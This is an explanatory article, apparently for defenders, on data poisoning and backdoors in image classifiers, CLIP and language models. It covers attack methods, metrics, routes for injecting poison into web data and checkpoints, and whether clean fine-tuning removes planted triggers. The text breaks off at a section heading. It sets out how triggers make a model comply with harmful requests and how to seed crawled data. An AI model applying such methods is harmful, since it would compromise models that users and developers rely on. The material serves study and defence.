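# Data poisoning and fine-tuning as a cure: does further training on clean data remove the influence of injected examples?

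## What data poisoning is and what it would mean to remove it

Data poisoning is adding or altering training examples so that a model trained on them misbehaves in the way an attacker wants. Attackers can do this because few people who build large models write their own training data. They scrape it from the web, hire contractors to produce it, or skip most of the training and start from a model that a stranger has published. Most computer security is meant to keep outsiders away from a system, but dataset builders "often invite the outside world in" (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*).

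Someone who discovers or suspects that their model has learned from poisoned data could train a new one from scratch, but that is expensive. A common first thought is therefore to fine-tune the existing model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, in the hope that enough clean examples will remove the influence of the bad ones. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), lists fine-tuning, along with pruning (deleting parts of the network) and retraining, as a way to repair a model in which someone has found a backdoor. Whether the hope is reasonable depends on what the poison changed in the model and on how the model would have to behave to count as clean.

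### How a few examples change a model

A neural network is a function $F_\theta$ whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, the parameters $\theta$. Training looks for parameters that make a loss small. The loss measures how far the network's outputs lie from the answers in the training data, added up over all the examples:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i),\,z_i\big)$$

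where $x_i$ is an input and $z_i$ the answer attached to it. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so the training program creeps towards a solution. It takes a small batch of examples, works out the gradient (the direction in which the batch's loss rises fastest), and moves the parameters a small step the other way. Then it takes the next batch, and so on for thousands or millions of steps.

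This procedure treats clean and poisoned examples alike. Each poisoned example adds its own term to the sum, and each training step on it makes the planted answer a little more likely. Suppose an attacker adds photographs of stop signs with a yellow sticker, labelled "speed limit", to a set of road-sign photographs. The ordinary stop signs still train the network to answer "stop". But the network can lower the loss on both kinds of example by treating the sticker as decisive, and no clean example counteracts this because none contains a sticker. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tested a small version of this in *BadNets*, using handwritten digits with one bright pixel in the corner. They first checked that the corner was dark in every clean image. After training, they found that the network's first layer had filters dedicated to detecting the pixel.

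An attacker can also poison a model without adding a mark to the examples, though this takes more skill. Let $g_p$ be the gradient of the loss on the poisoned examples and $g_a$ the gradient of the attacker's loss, which is low when the model gives a chosen wrong answer to a chosen input. A training step of size $\eta$ on the poisoned examples changes the attacker's loss by roughly $-\eta\, g_a \cdot g_p$. When the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, so training on the poisoned examples also lowers the attacker's loss, even though the chosen input appears nowhere in the training data. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) used this alignment to build an attack. The altered images looked nearly unchanged to people and kept their correct labels, so a defender checking labels by eye would have accepted them.

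Poisoning a language model takes surprisingly few examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included documents in which gibberish followed a trigger string. At every size, 250 such documents were enough to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which made no visible difference. The researchers hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that contain poison, regardless of how much clean text it is trained on in between.

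Large models are trained in stages, and poisoned data can enter at any of them. Pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, usually uses web data. Fine-tuning adapts the pre-trained model to a narrower task. Post-training turns a pre-trained language model into an assistant or agent through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on human or automated judgements, and reinforcement learning.

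### Three aims

Attackers want different things, and the differences decide whether the owner of a model would ever notice.

- Indiscriminate poisoning makes a model worse across the board: a spam filter that has learned from junk mail stuffed with ordinary business vocabulary begins to discard legitimate mail.
- Targeted poisoning changes the output for chosen ordinary inputs, with no added signal: a speech recogniser mishears one particular person saying one particular digit.
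- A backdoor is a learned misbehaviour that appears only when a trigger is present: the stop sign reads as a speed limit once somebody puts a sticker on it.

Names vary between authors. NIST calls indiscriminate attacks "availability" poisoning, and *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) classifies backdoors as targeted attacks. Backdoors and targeted attacks are worth separating because anyone who knows the trigger can test for a backdoor, while the only sign of a targeted attack is a wrong answer on an input known only to the attacker. Indiscriminate poisoning is the least troublesome here because, as NIST notes, it usually shows up in the performance figures that developers already monitor.

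NIST traces the first known data poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Many later papers build on *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), in which Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked a classical type of classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. They trained it on 100 handwritten digits to tell one digit from another, for example a 7 from a 1, and then added one carefully placed example. In the runs they display, the error rate rose from 2–5% to 15–20%. Backdoors in deep image networks followed in 2017. Gu and colleagues trained sign detectors that read more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. They also put a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. The same year, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning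 Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) described a company insider slipping a few images, or a few tens of images, into the training set of a face-recognition badge system.

### Poisoning rate, clean accuracy and attack success

The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned. It can be very misleading without the absolute number of poisoned documents, so both should be reported when that number is known. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The percentages alone suggest that a much smaller dose was enough to compromise the largest model, although both models were trained on the same number of poisoned documents.

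Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on untampered test inputs. A well-made backdoor barely changes it. Across 90 versions of the digit attack, the poisoned networks' error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of the network trained only on clean data, and sometimes lower. The owner therefore can't use good clean accuracy to rule out a backdoor, only to confirm that the model still works on ordinary inputs.

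The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered or targeted test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For a classifier whose backdoor sends everything to one target class, *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) gives the usual definition:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{|\{x\in D_{nt}: f(T(x))=y_t\}|}{|D_{nt}|}$$

Here $T$ adds the trigger, $y_t$ is the target class, and $D_{nt}$ contains only test inputs from other classes, since otherwise a correct answer would count as a successful attack. A language model may have no classes, in which case the ASR is the share of triggered prompts that produce the attacker's target behavior, such as switching language or complying with a request the model would normally refuse.

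Even with the right denominator, an ASR means little without a result from the same test on a model that never saw the poison. Shen, Jiang and colleagues made this comparison for text classifiers in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022). They trained each classifier once on clean data and once on partly poisoned data, then tested both versions on the same sentences containing the trigger. The figures below are for BERT, a widely used language encoder.

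| Trigger and task | ASR, never poisoned | ASR, poisoned | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous trigger (BadNet), film-review sentiment | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 |
| Unusual sentence structure, film-review sentiment | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 |
| Poetic style, film-review sentiment | 79.45% | 93.35% | 13.90 |
| Biblical style, hate-speech detection | 89.55% | 90.67% | 1.12 |

Almost all of the roughly 91% ASR in the bottom row would have been there without any attack. Rewriting a sentence as verse, or in the manner of scripture, can confuse a classifier that was never poisoned. Sometimes it also changes what the sentence means, so that the "wrong" label is right. Shen and colleagues propose reporting the difference in ASR between the poisoned and clean models instead, which seems clearly better for judging whether a cure worked. If fine-tuning lowers the poetic-style ASR from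 93% to 80%, the backdoor may be entirely gone, whereas an ASR of 80% with the conspicuous trigger would mean that fine-tuning had removed little of it.

Image triggers also need to be compared with a baseline, because they can affect a network that has no backdoor. When Gu and colleagues put yellow squares on road signs, their clean network's accuracy dropped from 90.0% to 82.0% because part of the sign was covered. The backdoored network's accuracy fell to 1.3%. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors, found that models can acquire the same kind of weakness from clean data, without an attacker, for instance by always associating cows with grass. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call these "natural" trojans and warn that outsiders may be able to exploit them just as they would planted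 ones.

### What counts as removal

These baselines suggest that a cleaned model should behave like one trained without the poisoned examples. *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) sets this goal for removing the effect of falsely labelled data. Research on unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of identified training examples without retraining from scratch, has long used the same standard. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes ideal unlearning as producing a model equivalent to one retrained without the data in question.

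Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measure removal in two ways in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. The first is accuracy on inputs that the poison affects, such as images containing the trigger, scored against the true labels. The second is accuracy on all other inputs. The reference value for both comes from a model retrained on the training set without any of the manipulated examples. Both measurements are needed because a repair that destroys the network's ability to recognise anything will also destroy the backdoor.

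TrojAI rolled the two concerns into one score, which it called fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

The score is useful for ranking repairs of the same model, but it doesn't include a never-poisoned baseline. Using the table's numbers and assuming no loss of accuracy, a perfect repair for the conspicuous trigger, which lowers the ASR to the never-poisoned model's 8.92%, scores 0.91, while an equally perfect repair for the poetic style scores 0.15. A repair could score higher on the poetic style only by making the classifier better at poetry than a never-poisoned model, which is desirable but has little to do with removing poison.

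Retraining from scratch on filtered data is the remedy against which others are judged, but it works only as well as the filter. Goel and colleagues manipulated 1% of a training set, then retrained without the part of the manipulated data that a developer might have found. Removing 80% of it was not enough to undo the damage. In a set of 50,000 images, that would leave about 100 manipulated ones. Schoepf and Foster (2024) report the same weakness in *Potion*. With only part of the poison identified, full retraining healed 40.68% of it, while their own method, which edits the trained model, healed 93.72%. Together with the finding that 250 documents suffice at every model size tested, these results suggest that a developer should worry less about the percentage of poison a filter catches than about the number of examples it misses. For example, a filter that catches 750 of 1,000 poisoned documents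 still lets through 250, which may be enough for the attack to succeed.

Retraining is the standard only when the owner has the original data and can find nearly all of the poison in it. Someone who downloaded a finished model often can't meet either condition. Fine-tuning needs only a modest clean dataset and, for the image models of 2017, a few hours on one graphics processor, while full training could take weeks on many. But unlike retraining, which starts from random parameters, fine-tuning starts from the poisoned ones and changes them only as much as training on the new data requires, so it can't guarantee that the poison's influence is gone. TrojAI's final report still describes complete removal of a backdoor, without harm to the model's normal performance, as an unsolved problem.

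### Clean data after the poison, or poison in the fine-tuning data

Two quite different situations go under the heading of "poisoning and fine-tuning", and results from one often turn up as evidence about the other.

In clean fine-tuning, a model that is already poisoned is trained further on clean data, and the question of persistence is how much of the poisoned behaviour survives. The owner may be trying to remove the poison, or may only want to adapt the model, unaware that it is poisoned. Gu and colleagues tested the second case. They took a backdoored detector of American road signs, retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs, and put the trigger on Swedish test images. Accuracy on those images was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for a network adapted from a clean detector of American signs, so some of the backdoor had survived.

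In the other situation, the starting model is sound and the fine-tuning set contains the poison. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, on otherwise normal data mixed with examples in which the model complied with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. The attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed with the amount of clean data, which they varied widely.

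This result does not show that clean data is useless against a backdoor. In a mixture, the model keeps seeing poisoned examples that renew the behaviour, whereas in clean fine-tuning it no longer sees any. The same team also tested clean fine-tuning on a partly trained language model that had learned to switch from English to German at a trigger. Over at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text alone, the ASR fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been introduced.

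The distinction also changes what the owner can do. If the poison came in with the fine-tuning data and a copy of the earlier model still exists, the owner can discard the fine-tuned version, filter the small dataset and run that one stage again. This is retraining from a clean start with a fraction of the usual compute, though like any retraining it depends on the filter. If the poison was there from pre-training, or came with a downloaded model, the owner has no clean earlier copy and has to rely on further training of parameters the poison has already affected.

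## Finding where poison can enter a transfer or contrastive pipeline

Few developers train an image classifier from scratch. A shop that wants to sort product photographs might instead download CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI released in 2021. An encoder is a network that turns its input into a vector called an embedding. One of CLIP's encoders takes images and the other takes text, and they are trained together so that a photograph's embedding is close to its caption's. The shop freezes the image encoder, which means keeping its parameters fixed, and trains a small classifier on the embeddings of a few thousand of its own labelled photographs. Reusing a trained network for a new task is called transfer learning.

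The finished classifier depends on data from many people the shop has never dealt with. To find where poison could have entered, the owner can go through the stages in order and ask who could have changed something at each.

| Stage | Who could have added poison | What the owner can still inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Web data for pre-training | Anyone able to put content on a page that a crawler visits | Often nothing, unless the publisher released the dataset |
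| Downloaded checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters) | The publisher, or anyone who altered the file | The parameters and the model's behaviour |
| Frozen encoder | Nobody new, but earlier faults carry over | The embeddings of any image the owner chooses |
| Task dataset | Labellers, contractors, customers, the sites the images came from | Every example |

### Web data

The curators of a large image dataset often publish only links and captions, so each user has to download the images afresh. Some of the linked domains lapse. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, showed that an attacker can buy lapsed domains and serve new images in place of the ones the curators saw. Reese and colleagues point out that the buyer can then insert poisoned data at any time. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples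 in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, cite the attack as a realistic way to poison 0.01% of a web-scale dataset. Because of dead links, they could download only 2.3 million of the roughly three million captioned images in Conceptual Captions, a popular research dataset. Most of those links probably don't lead to a domain that is for sale, but a list of links doesn't guarantee that later users will get the images the curators saw. Publishing a checksum with each link would expose a swapped image, though it would also reject images that a site had merely resized.

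The 2024 paper's other route was Wikipedia. Many datasets copy it in periodic snapshots, so a malicious edit has to last only until the next snapshot. But Wikipedia supplies just 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open dataset for training language models, and most of the rest comes from ordinary web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on such a page would end up in training data. They split the probability into three parts:

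$$P(\text{included})=P(\text{page takes comments})\times P(\text{crawler's text keeps the comment})\times P(\text{filters keep the page})$$

To measure the first part, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive that most such datasets draw on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced the comments in their saved copies with poisoned text and ran the copies through the tools used for Dolma 3. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for length, repetition, language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%.

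That is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough. To get that many into the final dataset at this rate, an attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. The true number of pages may be higher, because they never posted to live sites and so didn't measure how many comments a spam filter would block. They also tested only one set of filters. Advertisements would not work for the attacker, because Common Crawl saves a page before they load.

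The filters themselves offered little protection. Ordinary comments survived them 7.2% of the time, not much more often than poisoned ones. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports the same pattern for published poisoning attacks, which pass reproduced curation pipelines at rates close to those of clean text. It also documents a case in FineWeb, a widely used public training dataset. In 2025, Common Crawl captured 53 pages from a maze generated by Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers. One of those pages is now in FineWeb, with a timestamp that matches the capture to the second. This shows that content made to frustrate crawlers can reach a released dataset and that developers can't count on quality filters to stop it, although a single junk page won't poison a model.

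Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. This helps against some kinds of poison, but a good rewrite keeps a page's meaning, including any fluently written false claims. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish-style attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's opinions.

### Downloaded checkpoints

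An attacker who can only plant web pages controls a tiny share of the data and has no say in how the developer trains on it. The publisher of a checkpoint has neither limitation. In what Huang and colleagues call "training-manipulation" attacks, the attacker changes both the data and the training objective, then releases the finished model for others to download. A malicious publisher is therefore not limited by how much poison can get through a web filter.

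The publisher may not need any poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could give a capable agent model a hidden malicious behaviour by editing fewer than ten neurons. This is tampering rather than data poisoning, but someone who downloads the model has the same cleaning problem. The post also reports that frontier AI agents can identify the anomalous edits, which is encouraging for owners who can inspect the parameters. The same inspection might not reveal a backdoor learned through ordinary training, which may change far more of the network.

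Tests on ordinary tasks won't reveal a backdoor, and its trigger can be very hard to guess. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* trained models to repair security flaws in code. On most projects, the models make only the repair. On code from the Linux kernel, they also add a line that logs the word "Hacked". The models recognise the kernel from file paths and coding style, so there is no secret word to search for. The training data included other C projects and other operating systems so that only Linux would set off the behaviour. This falls somewhere between a backdoor and targeted poisoning because the trigger is a property of ordinary inputs. A test suite without kernel code would never activate it.

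The extra line in that demonstration was harmless, but the consequences could be much worse with coding agents, which run commands as well as write code. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own commands on somebody else's machine. Poison can enter such an agent through its post-training data as well as its base model. For instance, a developer who trains it on recordings of another agent browsing the web also trains it on anything hostile pages got that agent to do.

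Records of where a model came from can narrow the search. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists model cards, dataset datasheets, signatures and hashes among the available tools, but cautions that they "do not independently establish behavioral safety". A matching hash confirms that the owner has the same model file the publisher uploaded, but the publisher may have trained that model on poisoned data.

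### Classifiers on a frozen encoder

Suppose the shop's downloaded encoder has a fault. The classifier trained on top of it never receives the photographs, only their embeddings. In the simplest and most common case, it computes one score per class by multiplying the embedding $f(x)$ by a matrix $W$ and adding a constant vector $c$:

$$s(x)=W f(x)+c$$

For any two images $a$ and $b$, the constant cancels, so

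$$\lVert s(a)-s(b)\rVert\le\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert f(a)-f(b)\rVert$$

If the encoder gives two images the same embedding, they get the same scores, whatever $W$ the shop learns. If the embeddings are merely close, some $W$ could still separate them, but training doesn't push $W$ toward it unless the shop's own photographs include examples of the problem, and clean photographs don't.

Jia, Liu and Gong (2022) exploited this in *BadEncoder*. They started with a clean encoder $f$ and trained an altered copy $f'$ to meet three conditions. Below, $x$ is an ordinary image, $x\oplus e$ is the same image with a trigger added, and $r$ is a reference image from the attacker's target class.

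$$f'(x\oplus e)\approx f'(r),\qquad f'(r)\approx f(r),\qquad f'(x)\approx f(x)$$

The first condition gives every triggered image nearly the same embedding as the reference image. The second keeps the reference image where a clean encoder would put it, so that a later classifier will learn its class correctly. The third keeps all other embeddings unchanged, which preserves the encoder's performance on ordinary images. A classifier trained on $f'$ with clean, correctly labelled data then learns to assign the reference class to that region of the embedding space. The attacker doesn't need to see the data or the classifier, but does have to guess that the owner will want a class that includes the reference image.

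The encoder can also be perfectly sound while the poison sits in the task dataset. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known attack of this type, feature collision, in *Poison Frogs!*. Suppose the attacker wants a particular photograph $t$ of a fish to come out as "dog". They take a photograph $b$ of a dog and alter it slightly to obtain a new image $p$ that meets two requirements at once:

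$$\lVert p-b\rVert\ \text{is small}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lVert f(p)-f(t)\rVert\ \text{is small}$$

Like the altered images in *Witches' Brew*, $p$ keeps its correct label, so both attacks are clean-label. But $p$ lies beside the fish $t$ in embedding space, so a classifier that learns to label $p$ a dog has to move its boundary, which leaves the fish on the dog side. One altered image could be enough when the encoder was frozen, because training never moves $p$ away from $t$. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers, the network could learn to separate the two, and the attack needed dozens of altered images.

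These attacks call for different checks. Feature collision leaves evidence in the task dataset, where an altered image's nearest neighbours in embedding space may mostly have a different label. After an attack like *BadEncoder*, every image and label in the task dataset is genuine, so auditing that dataset won't detect the attack.

### What one false caption does to CLIP

CLIP's encoders learn by contrastive learning, which pulls the embeddings of matching items together and pushes those of non-matching items apart. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs $(x_j,t_j)$. Let $s_{jk}$ be the similarity between the embedding of image $j$ and that of caption $k$, usually the cosine of the angle between them. The loss, which Huang and colleagues describe as contrasting images with texts and then texts with images, is

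$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{kj}/\tau}}\right]$$

where the temperature $\tau$ is a learned number that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near matches from good ones. The fraction inside the first logarithm, call it $p_{jj}$, is the probability the model gives to the right caption when it has to choose among all $N$ captions in the batch. The second fraction does the same for choosing an image given a caption.

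Now put one false pair into the batch: a photograph of a dog with the caption "a kid playing with a basketball". The loss has no term for whether a caption is true. It treats this pair as a match like any other, and the derivative of its first half with respect to the pair's similarity is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_{jj}}=-\frac{1-p_{jj}}{2N\tau}$$

The pull between image and caption is therefore strongest where the model assigns the match the lowest probability. Suppose that, in a batch of 1,024 pairs, the model gives the basketball caption the same probability as every other caption. Then $p_{jj}$ is about 0.001, the pair contributes $-\log p_{jj}\approx 6.9$ to the first sum, and the factor $1-p_{jj}$ is close to 1. A genuine pair that the model already matches with probability 0.9 contributes about 0.1, and its factor is 0.1. The pull is therefore about ten times as strong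 for the false pair as for the genuine one. The loss also pushes the dog photograph away from every other caption in the batch, including any that describe dogs.

The model can bring the two embeddings together by moving the photograph towards basketball captions or by moving the caption towards the dog, but only the first helps the attacker, because it makes the image encoder misclassify the photograph. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021), the poisoned image appears with several different captions about the same thing, so moving the image is an easier way to reduce the loss than moving all the captions.

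Carlini and Terzis tested this by training a model on Conceptual Captions with a few poisoned image-caption pairs. They used the model as a zero-shot classifier, which compares an image's embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a basketball", one for each class, and chooses the closest. The classes were the 1,000 in ImageNet, a standard labelled image collection. With three poisoned pairs among three million, or 0.0001%, the model assigned the attacker's chosen photograph to the attacker's chosen class in 40% of attempts. On a larger collection, 15 poisoned pairs among 15 million succeeded 20% of the time.

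To plant a backdoor, the researchers added a small checkerboard patch, covering about half a percent of the picture, to varied images and captioned them all with the target class. About 300 such images, or 0.01% of the data, gave an attack success rate of about 50%. In the poisoned model, two unrelated photographs normally had a similarity of around 0.1, but adding the patch to both raised it to 0.78. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy than a clean one.

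The attack did not always carry over to a classifier trained on the frozen encoder. When Carlini and Terzis trained one on the embeddings of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, targeted poisoning fooled it exactly when it fooled the zero-shot classifier. Backdoors, however, sometimes fooled only the zero-shot classifier, and they leave the reason open. Triggered images may end up close to each other and to the target's captions, but not close enough to the target's photographs for a new classifier to confuse them. An owner should therefore test the encoder and the finished classifier separately, because the encoder may still be vulnerable when the classifier passes.

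### Why so little poison is enough

Earlier clean-label attacks on supervised classifiers, which learn from human-assigned labels, needed to poison about 1% of the data on average. Carlini and Terzis needed a hundredth of that share for a backdoor and a ten-thousandth for a targeted attack.

Much of the gap comes from the absence of human labels. Someone attacking a carefully labelled dataset has to expect a person to look at each image, so the label must be right, the image must look normal, and the attacker can only alter the pixels slightly. Nobody checks the captions in a web scrape, so the attacker can write a false one, which is a much stronger signal. Automated cleaning removes duplicates and some obvious errors, but it was not designed to stop attacks.

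A false caption also doesn't stand out among so many careless ones. Huang and colleagues found images in Conceptual Captions that showed only the notice "this image is no longer available" but still had the original picture's caption. When they removed the most unusual 10% of the dataset and retrained, accuracy barely changed, so a good part of the dataset was contributing little.

CLIP also accepts any phrase as a target, so an attacker can choose one that appears in few clean captions, and a defender has no complete list to check. With a 1,000-class classifier, the defender can examine the 999 possible wrong classes one by one. Finally, Carlini and Terzis note that contrastive models overfit heavily, even compared with supervised classifiers, which makes a handful of odd pairs easier to memorise.

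The headline comparison needs some qualification, however, because it sets attacks that kept the labels correct against an attack that used false captions. Huang and colleagues ran a clean-label attack on CLIP, adding the patch only to images whose captions already mentioned the target. With 0.07% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 95% of the time on ResNet-50, the image network that Carlini and Terzis had used, but only 19% of the time on a vision transformer, a newer design. So even without false captions, contrastive training seems to reduce the share of data an attacker must poison, though by a factor nearer ten than a hundred and less reliably.

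The choice of trigger and network also makes a large difference when the captions are false. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, Huang and colleagues got an ASR of 100% with the patch on ResNet-50, twice what Carlini and Terzis had reported. This may be partly because Huang and colleagues wrote their false captions from the same templates that the zero-shot classifier uses. On the vision transformer, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the patch reached 99.8%, while a trigger that subtly warps the image reached 12.2%. All of these models were small by commercial standards, and the ResNet-50 versions had a clean accuracy of only about 17% on ImageNet.

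Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned images at 300 while varying the dataset from 50,000 to three million images, and the backdoor stayed about equally strong. With 75 poisoned images, the backdoor began to weaken once the dataset passed a million. As with the language models of Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples seems to predict an attack's success better than their percentage does, at least above some minimum. Larger networks were also easier to backdoor. The attack always failed on a network with one million parameters and always worked on one with 30 million.

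Web data can also give a model a "natural" trojan that no attacker planted. Huang and colleagues noticed 798 near-identical pictures in Conceptual Captions, all with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". They suspected that models had learned the picture as a trigger, so they used an optimisation method to search for a small pattern that would make a model connect any image with that caption. On ImageNet photographs, the pattern recovered from their own CLIP model had an ASR of 92.38%, and the one recovered from a public model released by the open-source project OpenCLIP had an ASR of 98.92%. A high ASR from such a search is limited evidence of a trojan, because an optimiser can sometimes find patterns that fool a network with no backdoor. The evidence is stronger here because the repeated pictures were in the data and the recovered patterns resembled the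 cake. Anyone could download the OpenCLIP model, so an owner tracing exposure has to consider accidental trojans as well as attacks.

### Poisoning CLIP through its captions

In these experiments the attackers wanted the image encoder to encode a picture incorrectly. Yang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, asked whether an attacker could instead make CLIP encode a description incorrectly. They studied an image search engine that returns the images whose embeddings are closest to the embedding of a user's sentence. An attacker might want innocent searches to return offensive pictures.

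The team started from OpenAI's clean CLIP and fine-tuned it on captioned photographs with false pairs mixed in, so the poison entered with the task dataset. The first attack tied all captions about one class of object to a single wrong image, the second tied them to images of a wrong class, and the third planted two of these class-to-class errors at once. The team scored the results mainly with Hit@K, the fraction of test captions for which at least one target image appears among the first $K$ results.

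| Attack | Captions and the images they should return | Poisoning rate | Hit@10, baseline | Hit@10, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | Sheep, one aeroplane photo | 0.08% | 0.032 | 0.968 |
| Single image | Boats, one dog photo | 0.24% | 0.036 | 0.784 |
| Whole class | Sheep, aeroplanes | 0.08% | 0.200 | 0.936 |
| Whole class | Boats, dogs | 0.24% | 0.116 | 0.516 |
| Two classes at once | Sheep, aeroplanes | 0.16% in total | 0.216 | 0.976 |
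| Two classes at once | Sofas, birds | 0.16% in total | 0.208 | 0.552 |
| Two classes at once | Boats, dogs | 0.52% in total | 0.120 | 0.604 |
| Two classes at once | Zebras, trains | 0.52% in total | 0.032 | 0.516 |

The sheep-to-aeroplane attack used 125 pairs, made from 25 images with five captions each. It brought an aeroplane into the top ten for 117 of the 125 test captions about sheep, none of which had appeared in training. This attack is harder than the single-image attack because the aeroplanes in the test were also new to the model, so the model had to learn a general link between sheep and aeroplanes. The boat and zebra figures come from a test collection of 3,900 images, compared with 500 for the sheep and sofas, so reaching the top ten is harder there.

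It is not entirely clear what the baseline measures. The paper first describes it as retrieval with randomly chosen captions, but elsewhere gives the same 0.200 as the result of a model fine-tuned on clean data. CLIP before any fine-tuning scored 0.032 on the same test. The increase is very large compared with any of these baselines. However, Hit@10 makes the damage look more complete than it was, because an aeroplane was the first result for only 28% of the sheep captions. Ordinary searches worked about as well as before, with a Hit@10 of 0.968 compared with 0.971 for the clean model.

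Freezing part of the model hardly helped. The sheep attack still reached a Hit@10 of 0.920 when Yang and colleagues froze the text encoder and trained only the image encoder, and 0.912 when they froze the image encoder instead. The loss allows either encoder to move towards the other, so an owner who fine-tunes CLIP on untrusted pairs has to treat both as exposed.

The attack also worked across datasets. The team planted the same error in Visual Genome, a separate collection of captioned images, and fine-tuned CLIP on it. Searches in the original test collection then had a Hit@10 of 0.960. Fine-tuning on clean data quickly countered this particular poison, but someone who downloads a version of CLIP that another person has fine-tuned is still exposed to any poison in that person's data, even if they never use the dataset themselves.

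## Predicting whether clean training will overwrite a poisoned association

Clean fine-tuning quickly broke the false link between sheep and aeroplanes that Yang and colleagues had planted in CLIP. It was less effective against the sticker backdoor of Gu and colleagues, whose network still misread stickered signs after training on clean Swedish ones. This is partly because Gu and colleagues retrained only the final layers. More generally, gradient descent changes a parameter only when the change would alter the loss on the current batch, so clean data correct only the associations they exercise. Clean data often include photographs of sheep but rarely include correctly labelled road signs with the attacker's sticker on them.

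### A backdoor in two weights

Suppose a classifier has to tell stop signs from speed limits using two features. The content feature $c$ is −1 for a stop sign and +1 for a speed limit. The trigger feature $t$ is 1 if the sign has a sticker and 0 otherwise. The classifier computes

$$s=w_c\,c+w_t\,t$$

and answers "speed limit" when $s$ is positive. Say that poisoned training left it with $w_c=4$ and $w_t=10$. A plain stop sign scores −4, which is correct. A stop sign with a sticker scores 6 and comes out as a speed limit.

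The owner now fine-tunes on clean photographs. The gradient for each weight is the slope of the loss with respect to the score, multiplied by the feature:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w_c}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial s}\,c,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w_t}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial s}\,t$$

In clean photographs $t=0$, so the gradient for the trigger weight is exactly zero, however many photographs the owner collects.

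That leaves only weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks every weight a little at each step regardless of the data. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay $\lambda$, the trigger weight after $n$ steps is

$$w_t(n)=(1-\eta\lambda)^n\,w_t(0)$$

At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.2, the decay shrinks a weight by two millionths of its size at each step. After 2,110 steps of decay alone, the weight would still have about 99.6% of its original size, and halving it would take about 347,000 steps.

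Clean training could still disable the backdoor without changing $w_t$ much, by raising $w_c$ above 10. The classifier would then label stickered stop signs correctly, and the ASR would be zero. This is unlikely at such a small learning rate, because the classifier already labels its clean photographs correctly and their gradients are small. But because it is possible, a low ASR doesn't prove that the association is gone.

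### Associations that clean data contradict

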